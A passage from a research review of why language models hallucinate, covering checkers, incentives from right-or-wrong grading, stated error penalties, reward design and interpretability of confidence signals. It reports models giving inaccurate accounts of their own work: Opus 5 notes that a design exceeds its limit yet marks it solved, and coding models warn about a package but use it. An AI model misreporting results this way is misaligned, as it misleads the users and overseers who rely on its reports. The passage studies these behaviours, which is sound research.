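A checker also rejects some correct work. As with the warning about invented medical details, this matters more when errors are rare. Jin and colleagues tried a stricter check, in which the model looked at the image again to settle one narrow visual question. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. Because these models were wrong so often, the check removed many more errors (2,809) than correct answers (1,064).

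At those rates, the check overturns more errors than correct answers only if at least a third of the accepted answers are wrong. If 4% of 10,000 accepted answers were wrong, it would overturn 96 errors and about 1,160 correct answers.

A second model can also raise false alarms about things it has not learned. In Song's experiment, the Gemini and GPT reviewers made 1,995 comments that matched no planted error, although some may have pointed to real defects. A keyword search suggested that in 136 of these comments, the reviewer said a real feature or tool did not exist. An agent that trusted such a reviewer might replace a correct, recent package with an older one.

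Tools raise false alarms too. On BigCodeBench, only 34% of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged contained an error. In *Bolo*, Li, Petrovic and Park (2026) built a more specialized checker for programs meant to load and run a particular machine-learning model. It flagged 91 of the 481 programs in one group, and a human expert judged 24 of those 91 to be valid. The expert also checked 91 of the 390 programs that had passed and found one faulty, which suggests that about four faulty programs passed in total. Li and colleagues recommend a final review by a person or a language model before discarding a flagged program.

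Extra checks also take time. The most thorough version of Chain-of-Verification uses one prompt to answer each question and another to compare the answer with the draft, though many of these prompts can run at once. In the static-analysis study, using the documentation-based checker to block invalid code as the model wrote it raised the average response time from 22 to 35 seconds.

Automated checks can be cheap. Li and colleagues' agents wrote programs for two further groups of models and ran each program to see whether it worked. This cost about 3 to 9 cents per model in fees to the language-model provider, not counting the graphics processor that ran the programs or the expert who reviewed the flagged ones.

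## Why training rewards guessing, and whether stating the cost of an error stops it

Checks would have fewer errors to catch if models abstained when they were likely to be wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual ways of training and grading models teach them to guess instead. The article, published in *Nature*, is the final version of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. The four models in its main experiment generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But when the penalty was three or nine points, each model would have scored higher by never answering.

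### Why a base model makes errors

Training has two broad stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a very large collection, and the result is called a base model. Later training turns the base model into an assistant and is meant to reduce its errors. The mathematical part of the argument concerns base models and predicts that they will make errors even if the collection contains no false statements.

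A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only copies true sentences from its training data. But pretraining rewards predicting text in general, and both models do that poorly.

The proof connects writing statements to the simpler task of sorting them into valid and invalid. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can do the sorting if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that

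err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test set that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous. The cutoff is 1/|E|.
- δ is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in the training text.

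The factor of two comes from the two ways the sorting can fail. First, the model can give an error a probability above the cutoff. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set but more than 1/|E| of what the model writes, so its share of the model's writing is more than twice its share of the test.

Second, the model can give valid statements a probability below the cutoff. If δ is near zero, the model writes low-probability statements about as often as the training text contains them. At most |V| of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of its low-probability output must be errors.

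If the statements are all birthdays, with one valid date and 364 wrong ones for each person, |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test set and δ is zero, at least 19.7% of the birthdays it writes are wrong.

### Birthdays that appear once

A second result predicts a minimum error rate from the training data. It applies to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, where one person's birthday gives no clue to anyone else's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

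The model may remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number also indicates how many people the data left out. This follows from Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance that the next observation will be something new from the share of past observations that occurred only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample belong to people mentioned once, about a fifth of further birthdays will belong to people the sample never mentioned. A base model has learned that sentences stating a birthday end with a date, so it supplies one for these people too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

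The exact bound subtracts further terms, which matter in small training sets. With 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, the 20% bound falls to about 18% for 100 million training examples and 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient training method can achieve an error rate close to the bound, so the bound can't be much higher in this simplified setting.

Country capitals appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Research papers also appear in many places, but models have often invented references. The article attributes this to a second cause, the model's poor representation of the facts, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. Counting letters is a similar case, because models process text as tokens, which makes individual letters hard to count. In the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered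 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK".

### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

The bound limits a model only when δ is small. Suppose 90% of the training sentences about birthdays give a date and 10% say that the writer does not know it. A model that always writes "I don't know" puts all its probability on a kind of sentence that makes up 10% of the data, so δ is 0.9. It also rejects every valid date in the test set, and these make up 45% of the set, so 2·err_iiv is 0.9. The two terms cancel, and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

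Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by raising or lowering the probabilities of all statements above the cutoff together. Adding more "I don't know" sentences to the training data does not remove the problem, because the base model learns to produce them about as often as they appear there, rather than whenever it lacks a fact.

Later training has no such constraint. Kalai and colleagues write that a model trained to avoid hallucinations should be poorly calibrated as measured by their δ, because it should abstain more often than its training text does. δ is narrower than calibration in the usual sense, and a model can abstain often while its confidence in the answers it gives still matches its accuracy.

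### Right-or-wrong grading

Later training can teach a model to abstain, but models still guess because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

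Taking a test does not change a model's weights, but developers use test scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which version to release. Some training applies the same scoring rule directly. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model attempts each problem several times, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In that test, WildBench, a language model grades answers out of ten. The grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an answer that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some hallucinations, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a partly invented answer. SWE-bench, which tests coding agents on fixing real software, gives a wrong fix the same score as an admission that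 the model could not find a fix.

The article compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first two rows give results for the questions alone. For the last two, the researchers also told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
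| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. It answered about 62% more of the questions, but only about 9% of these additional answers were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had prevented an error. One sentence in the prompt removed those abstentions, and a developer who tells an agent always to give an answer may do the same by accident.

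*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence about reinforcement learning. It tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including some with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Additional training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

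If training rewarded only right final answers, we would expect reasoning to make models abstain less. In HalluHard, DeepSeek's models did abstain less with reasoning than without it, but GPT-5.2 abstained more. Companies do not usually publish the exact rewards they use, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the rewards or from something else in the training.

### Stating the cost of an error

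Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring models the same way and stating the deduction in each question, so that a model can guess when the deduction is small and abstain when it is large.

Suppose a user wants an answer only if it is more than *t* likely to be right. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the probability of being right is *q*, the expected score for answering is

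*q* − (1 − *q*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so a model that maximizes its score answers exactly when the user would want it to.

| Target *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score if right 95% of the time | Expected score if right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
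| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | −2.00 |

A model might be 95% confident in a group of answers of which only 70% are right. At a target of 0.9, it answers because it expects to gain half a point per answer, but it loses two points per answer on average. It has followed the instruction correctly. The prompt states the penalty for an error, but the model has to estimate the probability that its answer is right, and nothing in the prompt corrects that estimate if it is wrong.

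Stating a penalty for errors can fail because the model ignores it or because the model overestimates its own accuracy. If the model abstains no more often as the penalty rises, it is ignoring the penalty. If it abstains more often but its answers still fall short of the target accuracy, it may be overconfident, or it may be adjusting too little.

### Four models told what an error costs

The main experiment in the *Nature* article put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models in February 2026. The researchers also tested a simple consistency check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The score in the table is right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of questions. The number of wrong answers, in the second column, is the first column minus the third.

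| Model | Right, cost not stated | Wrong, cost not stated | Score, cost not stated | Score, cost of 1 stated | Score, cost of 1 stated and consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the cost of an error raised every model's score, by 0.03 for Gemini and by 0.20 for Grok. The consistency check raised the scores further. Without a stated cost, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would have a reason to leave the check out.

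At stated costs of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, meaning that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right at a cost of 3 and fewer than 90% at a cost of 9. The models abstained more as the stated cost rose in all cases but one, so they did not simply ignore it. Either they adjusted too little or they overestimated their accuracy. The experiment doesn't show which, because the models did not report how confident they were.

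Kalai and colleagues also conclude that stating the scoring rule makes the check worthwhile even when errors carry no penalty. But a model gains nothing by abstaining under that rule, so they used a different version of the check, in which the second step picked the better of the two answers. This result shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but not that accuracy-based grading would reward abstention.

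### Engineering problems with no solution

The consequences of an error had a larger effect in some of the tests that Yang and Wang (2026) report in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. They gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load was high enough to collapse the beam or the speed was high enough to burst the disk, so at least one of the requested quantities did not exist. Models could mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

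In one version of the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 9 and "cannot solve" scored 0. With this version, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and Claude Opus 5 also rejected all 18, up from 9. Neither model rejected a solvable disk. Only the result for Opus 4.8 remained statistically significant after Yang and Wang corrected for their 40 comparisons.

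The same prompt led Claude Haiku 5.5 to reject 16 of the 20 beams that did have a solution. Some of those rejections may have been good decisions under the stated rule. Haiku had solved only 14 of these beams without the prompt, and a model that is right 70% of the time should not answer when an error loses nine points, unless it can tell which of its answers are right. The prompt would still have made Haiku nearly useless on beams for an engineer who needed the results.

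The prompt also reminded the models that they could decline, which may account for part of the effect. In a separate test, Yang and Wang stated no penalty and only reworded the rule for declining, from declining if the model could not give a valid answer to declining if any requested quantity had no valid value. Opus 5 then rejected 10 of 20 impossible beams, up from 3. A test that mentions declining equally clearly with and without a penalty would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reminder.

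Opus 5 could identify impossible designs when asked about them directly. On 40 new impossible designs, it accepted 21 when asked for a full set of results under the new rule. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40, with no false alarms on the solvable designs. In 10 of the 21 accepted cases, its reply stated that the load or speed was over the limit, then reported the problem as solved. This resembles coding models that warn about a package and use it anyway. A calculation tool made no detectable difference. On the earlier problems, Opus 5's own code often printed a limit below the stated value, and the model still reported success.

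The best newer models did not need a stated penalty. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems they received and no solvable ones. But the test covers only two types of problem, each with a limit that a model can calculate, and a model asked for an obscure date has no such limit to calculate.

### Training a model to follow a stated target

Developers can train a model to respond sensibly to a stated penalty for errors. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random confidence target *t* in each training prompt and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) for each error, but the trained model's hallucination rate barely changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a step in the training algorithm.

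The algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group vary. This division removes the information about how large the penalty for a wrong answer is. Suppose a model gives eight answers, six right and two wrong. The table shows how strongly training encourages or discourages each kind of answer.

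| Target | Reward for right and wrong answers | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.5 and −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | +0.58 and −1.73 | +2.5 and −7.5 |

With division, a target that sets a nine-point penalty for errors has the same effect as one that sets a one-point penalty, unless the group contains all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

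He and colleagues removed the division, but then a few errors at high targets could dominate the training. The penalty for an error grows without limit as the target approaches 1 (at 0.99 it is 99 points). They therefore scaled down all the rewards at high targets, gently at first and more strongly later. Scaling all the rewards for a target by the same factor does not change when answering is worthwhile.

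With this method, a model with 4 billion weights learned to respond to the target. Across eight tests, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% of questions and the accuracy of the remaining answers from about 68% to 81%. That average was still 9 points below the 0.9 target. When told to answer everything, the model was nearly as accurate as one with ordinary right-or-wrong training (57.4% against 58.2%), so learning to abstain reduced its ability only slightly.

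The results differed greatly between reasoning and recall. The scores in the next table are averaged over ten targets *t*, from 0 to 0.9. A right answer earns 1 − *t*, an error loses *t*, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

| Test | Right when told to answer everything | Score after right-or-wrong training | Score after training with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 20% | −0.16 | 0.06 |
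| AA-Omniscience | 14% | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 5% | −0.21 | −0.11 |

Training with targets improved all three scores, but on the two tests of factual recall, the model would still have done better by never answering. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after right-or-wrong training. The model evidently abstained more often but was little better at choosing when to abstain. A larger model, with 30 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

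He and colleagues suggest that errors on mathematics problems leave more room for improvement because the model can solve some of them, while errors on SimpleQA more often come from missing facts. Missing facts explain why accuracy stays low, but a model that can detect that it lacks a fact could still abstain. The training questions may also matter, since they came from mathematics and HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and not from tests of obscure facts. In the earlier experiment by Asaria and colleagues, small models that had learned to say "I'm not sure" also kept making most of their high-confidence errors.

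### Accuracy and abstention vary separately

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues, shows how much current models differ in how readily they abstain. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

A second measure, the net score, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

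On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in its row follow from these two.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
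| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Score if an error cost 9 points | about −130 | about 18 |

Fable's rate of 69% means that when it fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. About three-quarters of the answers it gives are still right.

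Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. Fable scores higher if errors aren't penalized, Carbon scores slightly higher if each error loses one point, and at nine points Fable would score far below a model that never answered. The last row is only an illustration, since nobody told the models about such a penalty. Every model was instructed to answer only if it was confident, so the difference in how often they abstain comes from the models, not the prompt.

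A model with little knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate. On the earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably abstained on almost everything. Among the larger models on the newer version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Voss reports 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11%, so Voss's figure may be for a different model, setting or version of the test.

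Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found only three models with a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. That score and the more recent 54 come from different versions of the test, so they are not directly comparable. But the newer version removed questions that had become too easy and gives most models lower scores, so the change in questions cannot explain the rise.

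### Objections to the incentive account

The theorem applies to base models, but people use models that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Their explanation for why errors persist therefore rests on their argument about grading. They support it with a survey of tests and a demonstration that scoring by accuracy penalizes a useful check, but they offer no experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules.

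The work by He and colleagues comes closer to such an experiment. Changing the rewards changed how often their models abstained, which supports the incentive account. But the account has limits, because the models still guessed too often on obscure facts even when the reward was designed to discourage guessing.

The main inequality relates two error rates that come from the same model's probabilities, but it doesn't predict how large either will be. The result about facts that appear once does make a prediction from the training data, but it applies only to facts that follow no pattern and to data without errors, and real training text contains errors. If tutorials repeat the wrong name for a software package, as Churilov suggests, a model can learn that name well and confidently recommend a package that doesn't exist, no matter how its developers grade uncertainty.

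Missing knowledge doesn't account for all the errors either. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they were tested on but failed to recall at least a quarter of them without reasoning. In Yang and Wang's experiments, Opus 5 could correctly judge that a design was impossible, and sometimes wrote this down, but still marked the problem as solved. Marking it as solved wasn't a guess made under uncertainty. Training that rewards complete answers might still have caused this, but the same incentive could then explain almost any wrong answer.

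Accuracy-based leaderboards also do not force developers to build models that guess, since companies that compete on many of the same tests have released models as different as Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The leaderboards are changing too. Version 4.2 of Artificial Analysis's overall index included AA-Omniscience, so wrong answers lowered a model's headline score. The company's current test of legal agents gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

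Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so tests that always specify this are less realistic. Tests that accept only an answer or an abstention also leave out useful replies such as "I would guess 1874, but check the date".

For agents, somebody would have to decide what the penalty covers. A coding agent may choose ten packages, edit twenty files and write a report, and a rule about "a wrong answer" does not specify whether one outdated version number counts. If it does, an agent with a 90% target for the whole task might decline most long tasks, but if it does not, the agent can invent small details without penalty. The experiments with stated penalties and targets described here all scored answers to separate questions, so they do not show how an agent would apply a penalty over a long run.

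## What happens inside a model when it is wrong and confident

A model can respond sensibly to a stated penalty only if something in its computation tracks whether an answer is likely to be right. Researchers have found such signals, and altering them has changed whether models answer. But the signals mostly reflect how familiar a name is or how much one answer stands out from the others, and both can be strong even when the answer is wrong.

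### Reading and altering activations

As a model processes a text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each of the model's many layers adds to the numbers in every list. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and units called neurons transform the list at each token. The final list at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

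A property of the text often corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be more or less present in the activations. To measure how strongly it is present, researchers multiply the activations by the direction, number by number, and add up the results. If the activations are (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 1.8 + 0.8, or 2.6. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations, which is called steering. Adding five times the direction in this example changes the activations to (6, 5) and raises the reading to 7.6, and the model continues from the altered numbers.

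Researchers commonly find a direction in one of two ways. The first is to fit a direction, called a linear probe, to labelled examples, such as answers marked right or wrong. The second is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for from the texts in which it is active.

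A reading that tends to be high before wrong answers shows only a correlation, because the model may not use that information. If steering along the measured direction changes the answer, the direction has a causal effect. Even then, a strong intervention can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so the result may not show how the model normally works.

### Features for known and unknown names

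Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between. Then they searched for features that were active at the end of names in only one of the two groups.

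The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. The "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, they asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model declined much less often than usual. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The added direction was about twice as large as the activations, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

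Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made later attention heads draw less on the name, even when the name was known. Some of these heads normally carry facts about the entity to where the model writes its answer. The feature therefore seems to hinder recall as well as encourage refusal.

Since two correct facts were enough for an entity to count as known, these features distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They don't show whether the model has learned a particular fact. It may have learned a player's team but not the player's birthplace.

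Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that separates right answers from wrong ones when the model does answer. In an earlier Gemma chat model, the best feature was more active for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. It is also active on text that expresses uncertainty, such as a news report saying that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This result is correlational because the researchers measured the feature's activity but did not use it to steer the model.

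### A default refusal that a familiar name switches off

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which traces how features raise or lower one another's activation as the model produces a particular token.

Anthropic first tested the model on an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologized and said that it could find no record of such a person. In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features was active. This group is on by default because features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate it.

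When the model was asked about Michael Jordan's sport, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

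| Question | Name familiar | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Suppressed | Right answer |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Partly suppressed | Wrong paper |

Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the same "known" features as Michael Jordan's. With the default refusal suppressed, the model had to give some title, and a famous paper in Karpathy's field was plausible. When the researchers substantially weakened the "known" features, the model eventually declined to answer. This is causal evidence, at least for this prompt, that familiarity suppressed the refusal.

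The evidence that the fact was missing is weaker. The researchers inferred this from the model's wrong answer and do not report rewording the question. Haiku may have stored the title of a Karpathy paper but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that this happens with many Wikipedia facts in larger models.

The researchers also warn that they found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

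The mechanism would explain why models in Fan and colleagues' experiments tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers but guess when asked about obscure real ones. It might also apply to invented package names such as `dotenv-vault-lite`, which are made of familiar words, but these case studies cover only questions about people.

### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

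A model can answer wrongly even when the name is familiar and the fact is stored. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found high-certainty errors on questions that the same model could answer. They first asked each question six times, once taking the most probable answer and five times with some randomness, and kept only the questions that the model consistently got right. They then asked those questions again in the school-project setting described earlier and in one about two students taking a test, which stated that guessing was better than not answering.

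They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's
- semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers have the same meaning

The threshold for each measure is the one that misclassified the fewest answers, counting both wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Of the model's errors on questions it could answer, 10% to 40% were above the threshold.

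Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make its errors more certain. In the school-project setting, about 20% of the original Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B's errors were about as certain as those of the smaller 9B version, or slightly more so.

The high-certainty errors also occurred on the same questions in both settings more often than chance would predict. For the instruction-trained Mistral on TriviaQA, the two sets of questions overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

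A model that abstains below a certainty cut-off will still make these confident errors. Raising the cut-off would catch more of them but would also discard correct answers, many of which have low certainty. The familiarity mechanism in Claude probably would not help either, because the model has learned both the name and the fact.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used steering to test whether the models held the facts. Steering can bring out stored information but cannot add a fact that the model never learned. It corrected up to 22% of errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, but less than 8% of errors on questions it consistently failed. This is causal evidence for the distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained. A probe trained on high-certainty errors outperformed general remedies by only 1% to 5%.

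### Does an instruction change the threshold or the signal?

An instruction to admit doubt might change the model's internal estimate of whether an answer is right, or it might only raise the threshold that estimate must reach before the model answers. If it only raises the threshold, the model will withhold the answers with the lowest estimates, both right and wrong, but will still give wrong answers with high estimates.

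*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase test of this idea. The researchers rewrote 1,000 SimpleQA questions as multiple choice with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. In the first phase, the models had to pick an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, adjusted to match accuracy more closely. In the second, they added a fifth option, abstaining, and told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question still had a right answer among the first four options.

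| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | – | 63.7% |
| Could abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low in the first phase. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. At 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

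However, GPT-4o's confidence was only loosely linked to whether it abstained, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in abstention by one standard statistical measure. If the model had abstained on the same number of questions at random, it would have got about 15.8% wrong and 27.6% right, which is not much worse than its actual results. The instruction reduced errors mainly by making the model answer fewer questions. GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones quite well (90% on a scale where 50% is chance), so the weakness seems to be in how the model used it.

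In the third phase, the researchers altered the activations of only one of the four models, Gemma. They took its average activations when it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, subtracted the average when it favoured one only weakly, and then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without the intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a movement of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

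This shows that the direction controls whether Gemma answers. It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. It was built from the gap between the best answer and the abstain option, so adding it could be expected to make Gemma abstain less often. A stricter test would use a direction built only from first-phase activations, before Gemma had an abstain option.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than *T*% confident, and varied *T* from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold and the first-phase confidence had about equally strong effects. If *C* is the model's confidence in percent, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

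*T* = 1.8*C* − 97.6.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would abstain half the time when the stated threshold equaled its confidence (*T* = *C*). At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time when told to answer only if it was more than 46% confident. Even at 100% confidence, the formula gives a threshold of 82%, so GPT-4o would abstain more than half the time if told to answer only above 90%. Yet raising the stated threshold by ten points increased the accuracy of the remaining answers by only about 1.1%.

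These results fit the view that an instruction moves the threshold, because the model's confidence in the first phase, before the instruction, still predicted which questions it would skip afterward. But they don't show that confidence stayed the same, because the first-phase measurement came too early to detect any effect of the instruction. By the fourth phase, when the researchers measured confidence again, the threshold had already affected it. They interpret this as a result of the model's decision, but an instruction that changed the confidence estimate itself could look the same. Applying one probe for correctness to the same questions under several stated thresholds would help distinguish these explanations.

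The wording of the instruction also mattered. The wording used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time in the second phase. The threshold account therefore describes models that responded to an instruction to abstain, and explains little about those that ignore it.

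There may also be more than one signal. In a separate step, the researchers showed each model its first-phase answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. This stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than the answer probabilities did, but in all four models it helped predict abstention even after accounting for those probabilities.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a sharper separation between accuracy and stated confidence in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it stated. Both probes worked, but in Qwen2.5 7B, the model they analysed in most detail, the directions the probes used were almost at right angles. Stated confidence can therefore change without any change in the signal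 that tracks accuracy.

Steering along the confidence direction changed how much confidence the models stated. Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on TriviaQA questions fell from 48% to 18% when steered one way and rose to 88% when steered the other. Using the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer reduced the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy by a factor of four to seven.

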